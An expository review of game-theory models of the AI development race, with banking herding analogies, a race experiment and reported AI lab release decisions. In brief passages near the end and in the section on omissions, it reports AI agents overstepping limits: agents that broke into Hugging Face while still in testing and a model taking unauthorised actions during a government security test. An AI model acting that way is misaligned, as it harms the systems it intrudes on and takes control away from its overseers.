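A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

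There is also a critical number of firms above which each firm expects to lose rather than gain from reaching AGI, yet they keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

In the 2025 model, a company that restricts its technology loses only its competitive advantage, whereas in the 2026 model, safety takes resources that the firm could have used to move faster. Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, but for a different reason. In their model, a team with many rivals rarely wins, so it rarely faces the results of its own carelessness.

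Merging five developers into two would lower the risk in the 2026 model but raise it in the 2025 model. The 2026 model is probably closer to the real industry on this point, since safety testing takes staff and computing power that developers could use to build their next AI system. But a merger could still raise the risk if the merged company used its larger budget to move faster.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AI safer when there are few firms, because they have room to spend on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI less safe when there are few firms and safer when there are many.

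Two other policies work by changing what rivals expect. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, the others slow down too, and all of them may benefit. A public project that puts safety first could have the same effect on private firms. A company that wants to keep its place and spend more on safety may support rules that bind the whole industry, so executives who ask for regulation while investing billions in AI may be sincere.

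### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

According to investment theory, companies usually have a reason to wait before making a risky decision they cannot undo, because they may learn more in the meantime. The worse a mistake would be, the more valuable it is to wait. David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this reasoning can fail when a mistake by one side harms both.

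His model has two players and one decision. The player that deploys AGI first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and produces a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise each player loses D. The two players expect

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose deploying costs 10, the AGI is worth 30 to the leader and has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing from it, and a disaster costs each player 200. The leader expects 24 − 40 − 10 = −26, and the follower expects −40. The leader therefore loses money by deploying but would lose more by following. The expected loss of 40 from a disaster is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which position is better.

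A player prefers to lead as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 12.5 in this example. But leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 62.5, and waiting is better for the two players combined until V reaches 112.5. If each player loses 400 instead of 200 in a disaster, the last two thresholds rise to 112.5 and 212.5, while the first stays at 12.5. A larger disaster therefore widens the "suicide region", Tan's term for the range of V in which a player deploys at an expected loss.

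The result depends on leaving out the possibility that both players wait. The follower expects −40 only because its rival deploys at once, with the same risk of disaster. If neither deployed, each would get 0, which is better than −26. Restraint can be stable in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, but Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way. His argument is therefore convincing for a company that is certain its rival will deploy, but it cannot be used to show why the company should be certain.

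A player that thinks its AGI is safer than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first. Suppose it believes its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, going first cuts its expected loss from 60 to 40. That gain of 20 exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the player would deploy even if its AGI had no other value. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the stronger its incentive to go first.

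Tan examines two ways of removing the suicide region. One is a penalty that only the leader pays. In the example, a penalty of 400 (twice the loss that each player would suffer) raises the threshold for deploying from 12.5 to 112.5. Because there may be no courts left after a global disaster, Tan proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. No company could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold.

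The other way is to share the prize. If the follower received about 44% of the value, the threshold would also rise to 112.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies agreements to share the winner's profits, using a model much like that of Armstrong and colleagues. Sharing profits should work like reducing hostility in that model, because it makes losing less bad for a team. In the earlier table, halving hostility (e) cut the chance of a disaster from 60% to 20% for five teams that know nothing about capabilities.

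Tan also expects monitoring to reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, but not near the end. A leader that knows its rival is years from being able to deploy can wait. But if a laggard sees that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which both firms can hold back, and find that a large enough danger stops the race. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The chance of a disaster per unit of time, called the hazard rate, depends on the more advanced firm. It falls to zero once both have stopped, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

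In one of their examples, the firms stop at the latest when the hazard rate reaches

β + γ/2,

where β is how quickly a firm's own progress raises the value of the prize and γ is how strongly its share depends on being ahead. With β = 0.3 and no rivalry over shares (γ = 0), they stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. With γ = 1, they may continue until it reaches 0.8. Rivalry makes the race much more dangerous, but the race still ends.

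The race ends because each firm can see what the other does. At the limit, a firm would want to stop even if its rival stood still. If one firm stops, the other notices and stops too, so neither has to worry, as Tan's players do, that its rival will carry on without it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind and still faces the danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster is certain. Distrust has a similar effect. When each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

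As monitoring improves, safety can fall before it rises. When a firm can detect a little sooner that the other has stopped, it loses less by letting the other stop first, so both may wait. A firm does better to stop without waiting only when detection is fast enough.

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, g, where 1 is the firms' top speed, and disasters become possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard rate is constant once capabilities get ahead of safety, lasting restraint is impossible below

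(1 − g)(α − β)

and possible above it. Unconditional racing remains an equilibrium up to (1 − g)α.

With α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine tenths of that speed. The firms then give up little growth by holding back, so even a modest danger justifies restraint. This gives safety research a benefit missing from the model of Stafford and colleagues, where such research could lead states to take more risks.

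Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see a rival's model only once it is deployed. A firm can then race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, firms keep holding back only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten this delay.

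Armstrong and colleagues found that more information raised the danger, but their model deals with a different kind of information. In it, teams learn how strong their rivals are and choose their precautions once, so they can't respond to one another's restraint. In the newer models, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can change course. A company that wants to slow the race should therefore be more willing to reveal its pace than the details of its technology.

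### Conditions that weaken or end the race

| Condition | Predicted effect | Model | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill counts for more than risk-taking | Teams take more precautions | Armstrong and colleagues | Only the winner's system can cause a disaster |
| Losing costs little | Developers have less reason to cut corners | Armstrong and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues | Rivals do not see one another's success as a catastrophe |
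| The finish line is distant and exposure is likely | Developers settle on safety | Han and colleagues | Exposed developers lose income |
| The laggard has little chance of winning | It waits | Stafford and colleagues | It cannot win even by cutting corners |
| A slight advantage rarely decides the contest | Players keep tighter restrictions | Polborn | Players find their way to the safest equilibrium |
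| There are fewer firms | Firms put more resources into safety | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Safety and speed compete for the same resources |
| The leader pays a penalty or shares the prize | Deployment comes later | *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Someone can enforce the payment |
| The danger to the firms is high and each can see the other stop | The race ends | Fudenberg and Koh | Firms respond quickly and trust each other |
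| Safety research is fast | Restraint becomes possible at lower risk | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Restraint costs the firms little growth |

### What the models leave out

The models are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Most of their numbers are illustrative. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is an exception. It treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar idea and tries to measure it during a simulated period of rapid AI progress. It separates the effect of rivalry for the prize from the effects of impatience and of the danger that each developer imposes on others.

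Learning plays a small part in most of the models. In Tan's, AGI becomes safer the longer developers study it before deployment, but nobody learns from using earlier systems. Developers that release AI systems gradually say they do so partly to learn from them. If they are right, some early deployments make later ones safer, and the race models overstate how much speed reduces safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge does grow over time, but states can gain it by waiting.

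Reputation also gets little attention in these models. In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer that is exposed loses one round's income and starts the next round with a clean record. A real company could lose customers for years, which would give it more reason to be careful, though customers can punish only the failures they hear about.

Most of the models also treat a disaster as all or nothing, but a smaller accident might frighten the public, lead to new laws or ruin only the company that caused it. Tan doubts that such an accident would slow the race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything. It might have more effect in a market where several companies can prosper. The models also barely address failures that happen together. In Polborn's model, two equally loose systems share the same unknown danger level, so either both are safe or neither is. But the first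 catastrophe does everyone the maximum harm, so a second would add nothing.

Internal use is the hardest omission to defend. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes internal models from public ones, but it assumes that an internal model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. However, the agent that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested. Companies that agreed to delay their public releases could also keep racing and taking risks internally.

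## Why does the prospect of failing together deter so little?

Most of the race models assume that a disaster is equally bad for a company whether it fails alone or along with its rivals. Research on banking suggests that the difference can be large. A banker whose bank fails alone looks incompetent, and a competitor can take over the bank's business. If most banks fail at once, each banker has an excuse, and the government may have to rescue all the banks. Bankers therefore have reason to take the same risks as their competitors, even if this makes a joint failure more likely. Some of this reasoning applies to AI companies.

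### Sharing the blame

In *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), the economist John Maynard Keynes tried to explain why so many of the world's banks were close to insolvency. Banks protected themselves by lending less than a borrower's property was worth. By convention, they considered a margin of 20% to 30% enough for property that was easy to sell. When the prices of many goods and shares fell by 40% to 50%, this margin proved too small at banks in many countries at once. Keynes remarked that a "sound" banker is one who, if he is ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his ...", so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it.

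Keynes did not explain why anyone would accept this excuse. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers an explanation based on managers' concern for their reputations. In the model, as described in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), two managers decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Neither the managers nor their employers know whether either manager is able. Able managers all receive the same useful information, while the others receive noise. Once the result is known, employers revise their opinions of both managers.

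Suppose Ann decides first and Ben second, and each has a 50% chance of being able. The investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. An able manager's information is right 80% of the time, and other managers' information is right half the time. The table gives the chance the employers should assign to Ben being able if they assume both managers acted on their own information.

| | Ben was right | Ben was wrong |
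|---|---|---|
| Ann was right | 65% | 13% |
| Ann was wrong | 53% | 46% |

Ben's reputation hardly suffers if he and Ann are both wrong, because two able managers can be unlucky together. But two able managers never disagree, so if Ben is wrong and Ann is right, he is probably not able.

Now suppose that Ann invests, but Ben's information suggests that the investment will fail. Their information conflicts, so success and failure are equally likely. If Ben refuses to invest, the employers will put his chance of being able at 53% or 13%, an average of 33%. He therefore copies Ann, because if he always does so, the employers learn nothing about him and their estimate stays at 50%.

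Ben's employer may lose money because he copies Ann. If the investment gains 10 when it succeeds and loses 15 when it fails, Ann is right to invest on good information, but Ben's employer loses 2.5 on average when he follows her. If a hundred more managers came after him, they would all copy Ann too, and the whole industry would rely on one person's information.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers herd in this way only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in special cases, such as when the odds start exactly even. If the investment starts with a 60% chance of success, Ben copies Ann even if able managers make their mistakes independently. After Ann's and Ben's information cancels out, the investment is still more likely to succeed than fail, and Ben wants to be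 proved right. But being wrong along with Ann doesn't protect him in this case, because managers can share the blame only if able managers tend to make the same mistakes.

Employers can encourage herding by paying managers according to how they perform relative to others. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model in which a fund manager earns less if she does worse than a benchmark, so she moves her investments closer to it. Her employer may still want this contract because comparing her with others helps show whether she is working hard.

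### Rescues that come only when many fail

Herding can also be profitable if the government rescues companies only when many of them fail. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks that each choose one of two industries to lend to. If only one bank fails, the other can buy it and run it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run them badly, so the regulator may do better to rescue the banks. The regulator would like to discourage the banks from failing together by ruling out a rescue in advance, but they know it would change its mind once both had failed.

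Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of failing. The banks fail independently if they lend to different industries and together if they lend to the same one.

| Outcome for a bank | Different industries | Same industry |
|---|---|---|
| It survives and buys its rival | 9% | 0% |
| Both fail and the regulator rescues them | 1% | 10% |

If buying a failed rival is worth G to a bank's owners and a rescue is worth R, they expect 0.09G + 0.01R when the two banks lend to different industries and 0.10R when both lend to the same one. They therefore choose the same industry if R is greater than G. This makes neither bank more likely to fail, but it makes both failing together ten times as likely. A supervisor who examined each bank separately would not notice the added risk.

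The regulator could make a rescue less attractive by taking most of the owners' shares in return. But owners left with only a small stake may run the bank badly, which limits how much the regulator can take.

Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have more reason to herd than large ones, because a small bank can rarely afford to buy a large one that fails. They cite a study of American banks' lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, which found that regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. The regional banks may have hoped for a rescue, but they may also have thought that the large banks were better informed. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that researchers can rarely distinguish between such motives using investment data.

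The prospect of a rescue can also encourage banks to take risks. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, Farhi and Tirole (2012) write, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." They study banks that grow faster by relying on short-term loans, which they may be unable to renew in a crisis. The central bank can save them by cutting interest rates, but this affects the whole economy, so much of the cost is the same however many banks need help. Suppose that a rate cut costs the economy 50 and each bank failure costs it 10. The central bank will let three banks fail, at a cost of 30, but will rescue eight, whose failure would cost 80. If most banks rely on short-term loans, a bank that avoids them therefore gives up growth to protect itself from a crisis in which the central bank would have rescued it anyway.

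Splitting large banks into smaller ones would not help in this model, because the central bank responds to the total number of loans at risk. Farhi and Tirole instead recommend limits on short-term debt, applied if necessary only to the institutions the government would be most tempted to rescue.

### Citigroup in 2007

In July 2007, Charles Prince, chief executive of the American bank Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing, "you've got to get up and dance", a remark CNNMoney later reprinted. He resigned that November, on the day Citigroup announced losses of $8 billion to $11 billion on its assets, according to Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent*. The bank later needed $45 billion of public money to avoid collapse, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for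 crisis and bailout*.

In April 2010, Prince told the official inquiry into the crisis that his remark had been about lending to private-equity firms, not mortgages, according to RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010). He also apologised that his management team, "like so many others", had failed to foresee the collapse, an apology close to the excuse that Keynes described.

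The excuse did not work very well. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis had been avoidable, though three of its members signed a dissent. The rescue saved the bank, but Prince had already lost his job, and the shareholders lost most of their money.

Citigroup is a good example of a company under pressure to keep up, but not of one that counted on a rescue, because nothing in Prince's testimony suggests that he expected one. HousingWire reported that he also told the inquiry he would not have paid attention to $40 billion of mortgage securities with top credit ratings. He did not know his bank was taking this risk, so he could not have chosen to share it.

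### How far the parallel with AI goes

AI companies already compare themselves with their peers when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did in its reply to California's lawsuit. This defence could persuade people, because developers use similar methods and hire from the same small group of researchers. If every company's tests missed the same danger, outsiders might conclude that nobody could have found it. But several of these companies' leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe, so they could hardly say afterwards, as Prince did, that they had not foreseen it. They would have to argue that no company could have prevented it alone.

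AI companies also face pressure from investors, who can see within months that delaying a model has reduced revenue but cannot see a disaster that the delay prevented. A chief executive who slows down alone will therefore probably look worse than one who keeps pace, unless something goes wrong. Even so, companies may release models at similar times because they gained access to better chips or learned of the same discoveries at about the same time, not because they are copying one another.

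It is less clear that AI companies expect government support. But a government would face a problem like the one in Farhi and Tirole's model. If one company's model turned out to be unsafe, the government could order the company to withdraw it, and customers could switch to another. If all the leading models had the same fault, withdrawing them could disrupt hospitals, banks and public services, so the government might leave them running. A company whose model shared its rivals' faults would then be less likely to lose its business than one whose model had a fault of its own. (Whether models from different companies are likely to share faults is a technical question.)

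Banks can collapse faster than AI companies. Depositors can all demand their money back at once, so a government may have only days to save a bank. An AI company's customers can leave, but they can't withdraw money it has already spent. If investors refused to provide more money, a company with large losses would eventually fail, but a government would usually have time to let that happen in an orderly way.

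A central bank can also act as a lender of last resort, lending to banks when nobody else will. This works because a bank in a crisis needs money. AI companies have no such lender, and money would not solve the worst problems their systems could cause. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous virus, a government could pay the developer's debts, but it could not undo the release.

Most of the harm from such a disaster would also fall on outsiders. A developer already has reason to ignore most of that harm, so expecting a rescue would add little to its willingness to take risks. Shared blame and government support probably matter most for disasters that could ruin a developer but would leave courts, customers and governments able to respond.

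If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to excuse or rescue the company. An executive who expected this could take no comfort from failing along with others, but might still race because a rival would create the danger anyway, as in the race models.

### What a company can gain by surviving

A company that stays safe while its rivals fail may take over their customers. Acharya and Yorulmazer's model calls this gain G, and banks in the model lend to different industries when G is worth more than a rescue. They also cite a model by Perotti and Suarez in which surviving banks gain from reduced competition, which gives each bank more reason to stay solvent.

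Governments can increase this reward. Farhi and Tirole describe later work by Acharya and Yorulmazer, which finds that helping healthy banks buy failed ones has much the same immediate effect as rescuing the failed banks, but also gives banks a reason to take different risks beforehand. Similarly, after an AI failure, a government could move public contracts to developers whose systems still worked. This would reward caution only if some developer had a system without the same fault.

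In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes a related argument about the companies and countries that develop and use AI. He expects AI accidents to become common, so he argues that the eventual winner will be whoever gains the most after subtracting the cost of accidents. In his illustration, the runner-up gets advanced AI later than the leader but eventually overtakes it because its accident costs are 5% lower.

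How long the runner-up takes to catch up depends on how much accidents cost. Suppose that AI brings each company 100 a year, that the runner-up starts five years late, and that its accidents cost 5% less than the leader's. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, the leader keeps 10 and the runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up catches up about 11 years after it starts. If accidents cost the leader only 20 a year, catching up takes 400 years. Jackson likewise considers resilience less important when accidents cost little. His scenarios are hypothetical, and much of the resilience he has in mind comes from limiting the damage after an accident. A company could invest in that without delaying a release.

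The reward for waiting also depends on how likely the rival is to fail. In the earlier example, a company that waits while its rival deploys earns 10. Suppose the rival's system then fails, and the company that waited loses nothing and gains business worth G. If each deployment has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster after both deploy costs each company 100, waiting is more profitable than deploying only if G is more than 605. That is over seven times what a company earns by deploying alone. If the chance is 20%, G only has to be more than 20. So the prospect of taking over a rival's business does little to encourage caution when disasters are unlikely, however terrible they would be for everyone else.

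Even these figures depend on the public distinguishing careful companies from careless ones, which it did not do after Three Mile Island. Jackson also expects the costs of serious AI accidents to spread to companies that did not cause them. A cautious company can take over a failed rival's customers only if it still has the money and a good enough model to serve them, so it too has a reason not to fall too far behind.

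## Do people and companies take more risk when they fall behind?

In an experiment published in July 2026, people in a simulated technology race were more likely to take a risk after their rival had taken one. It is less clear that being behind made them take it. Sources have told reporters that AI companies hurried under pressure from rivals, but companies have also held models back while their rivals kept going.

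### A race for £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and asked each pair to play companies racing each other for technological supremacy. Han had earlier modelled a similar race between two developers.

In each round, the two players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player's company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Each player then sees the other's choice and how far both companies have moved. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

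In each round, players also earn 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

A winner that chose Unsafe in any round may suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum is 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. Players who tie face the same risk, but players who lose the race face none.

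The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race (the average length), calculated from these rules.

| The player chooses | The rival chooses | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
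| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe, and it leaves the player far better off than a tie would, even when the maximum risk is 90%. But if both players end up choosing Unsafe every time, they get 27 each at a maximum risk of 60%, less than half of what they would have got by both playing Safe. At a maximum risk of 10%, they do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both play Safe.

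### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting any data, and the data did not support them. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

The researchers also expected a player's general attitude to risk to affect the player's choices in the race. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed sum to a coin toss between almost nothing and a large sum. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

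The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people become more careful as the danger to themselves grows.

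### Copying a rival and catching up

After getting these results, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people and leave out the first round, when players had no earlier move to respond to.

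Players copied their rivals, which was the clearest pattern in the results. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 83% and 90% in the two most detailed regressions. That increase would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into about 65%. In simpler regressions that average over all situations, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds.

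Another statistical model, which the researchers preregistered to test attitudes to risk, gives a smaller effect. A rival's Unsafe move raises the odds that a player also chooses Unsafe by about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The model gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking, so it attributes to the pair some of what the other regressions attribute to copying. It may therefore underestimate copying, since a pair could have a high baseline because its members provoked each other early on.

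Being behind had a weaker and less consistent effect, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by 34% in one detailed regression and 27% in the other, but only the 34% result is statistically significant. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The simpler regressions find no significant effect of position.

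The rules of the game are part of why it is hard to tell whether players take more risk when they fall behind. The only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders are mostly people who tend to choose Unsafe anyway. This could hide a real tendency of laggards to gamble. On the other hand, a player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback, so a player who is far behind risks almost nothing by choosing Unsafe. The researchers interpret the behaviour of laggards as fear of falling behind, but some laggards may have noticed that the risk no longer applied to them.

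Earlier experiments on contests also support the idea. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward. The results varied with the rules and with whether people had won or lost before.

Copying matters for AI companies even if their position in the race does not, because a company that avoids being last copies its rivals' pace. Copying can also lead to safer choices. Players who had just seen a rival choose Safe were more likely to choose Safe themselves, as companies in an assurance game would be.

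The researchers also simulated a population of players with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When successful strategies spread quickly, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying at 60%, and starting Safe and then copying at 90%. But the version of the simulation that best fits the real players' choices includes a lot of random behaviour.

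In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player whose choices had caused it, so nobody had to weigh harm to a rival or the public, and one player's caution could not protect the other. Every player also had a rival, so the results cannot show that people take more risks in a race than they would alone. A stronger test would give a head start to players chosen at random and let one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. Even then, people competing online for £2 might not behave like executives who have billions of dollars at stake and take advice from lawyers and safety staff.

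### Launches that rivals may have hurried

Google's response to ChatGPT is a well-known example of a company reacting to a rival's launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search, according to Fortune (2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. The alarm and the dates suggest that Google hurried, but they don't show whether it skipped any tests.

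The evidence about testing at OpenAI is more direct, though it comes from insiders. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

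Eight sources make it likely that testing became shorter, but the reason is less certain. City AM plausibly links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. But automated tests can do some of the work faster, and a model that only slightly improves on its predecessor may need less testing than GPT-4 did. To judge how much competition contributed, an outsider would need to know how long OpenAI would have tested the same models without close rivals.

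Google released its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by declaring a code red. He delayed several other projects to put more staff and computing power into ChatGPT. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Before the launch, Tom Warren of *The Verge* reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December but had moved its target up to 9 December because of pressure from competitors (quoted in Okemwa, *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*). OpenAI's executives told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release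 but was not the reason for its timing. Customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had built it before the code red.

Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI could not have built the model in response to Gemini 3, but it could have launched a nearly finished model a week or two early. Neither account shows that the company dropped a safety test. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety procedures, and that GPT-5.2 was better than earlier models on almost every measure of safety. If she is right, the company may have given up only some spare time in its schedule.

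Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He made a broader accusation, that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, confirmed that Anthropic's staff sincerely believe AI could be deadly, which is a different claim from Coxon's that the company puts winning first.

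In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that the gap between the power of AI and human control of it was widening. Staff also accused managers of putting the technology race above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. With so many sources, the complaint is hard to dismiss as the view of a few unhappy employees. But these insiders describe their companies' priorities in general, and their accounts do not show that a specific rival caused a company to shorten a particular test.

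### Launches that companies held back

Companies have also delayed models while their rivals kept going. In summer 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, then postponed it again without setting a new date. Altman said the company needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports.

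Anthropic waited longer to release its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It had the first of them in February 2026 but limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and made the models generally available. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

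Outsiders could see the restricted access and the June release. The February date and the account of what Anthropic gave up by waiting come from Amodei, who was defending his company against a critic and had reason to emphasise the sacrifice. His account also suggests that Anthropic could wait because it believed it was months ahead.

OpenAI was in a weaker position when it slowed the release of its Astra model on 7 August 2026. The company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It promised more testing and security and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its written safety policy required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

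OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative from its rivals, so it seems to have slowed down when a delay would hurt it most. But OpenAI had not announced a launch date before August, so outsiders can't tell whether the slowdown delayed the release by four weeks or hardly at all.

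That summer, both companies also paused some of their training. OpenAI stopped part of its work for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic at first said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic paused the training even though in February it had withdrawn a written commitment to such pauses.

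In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) suggests that the two companies had begun competing to appear more concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed slowdowns it could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they do not show that either company would slow down before something went wrong.

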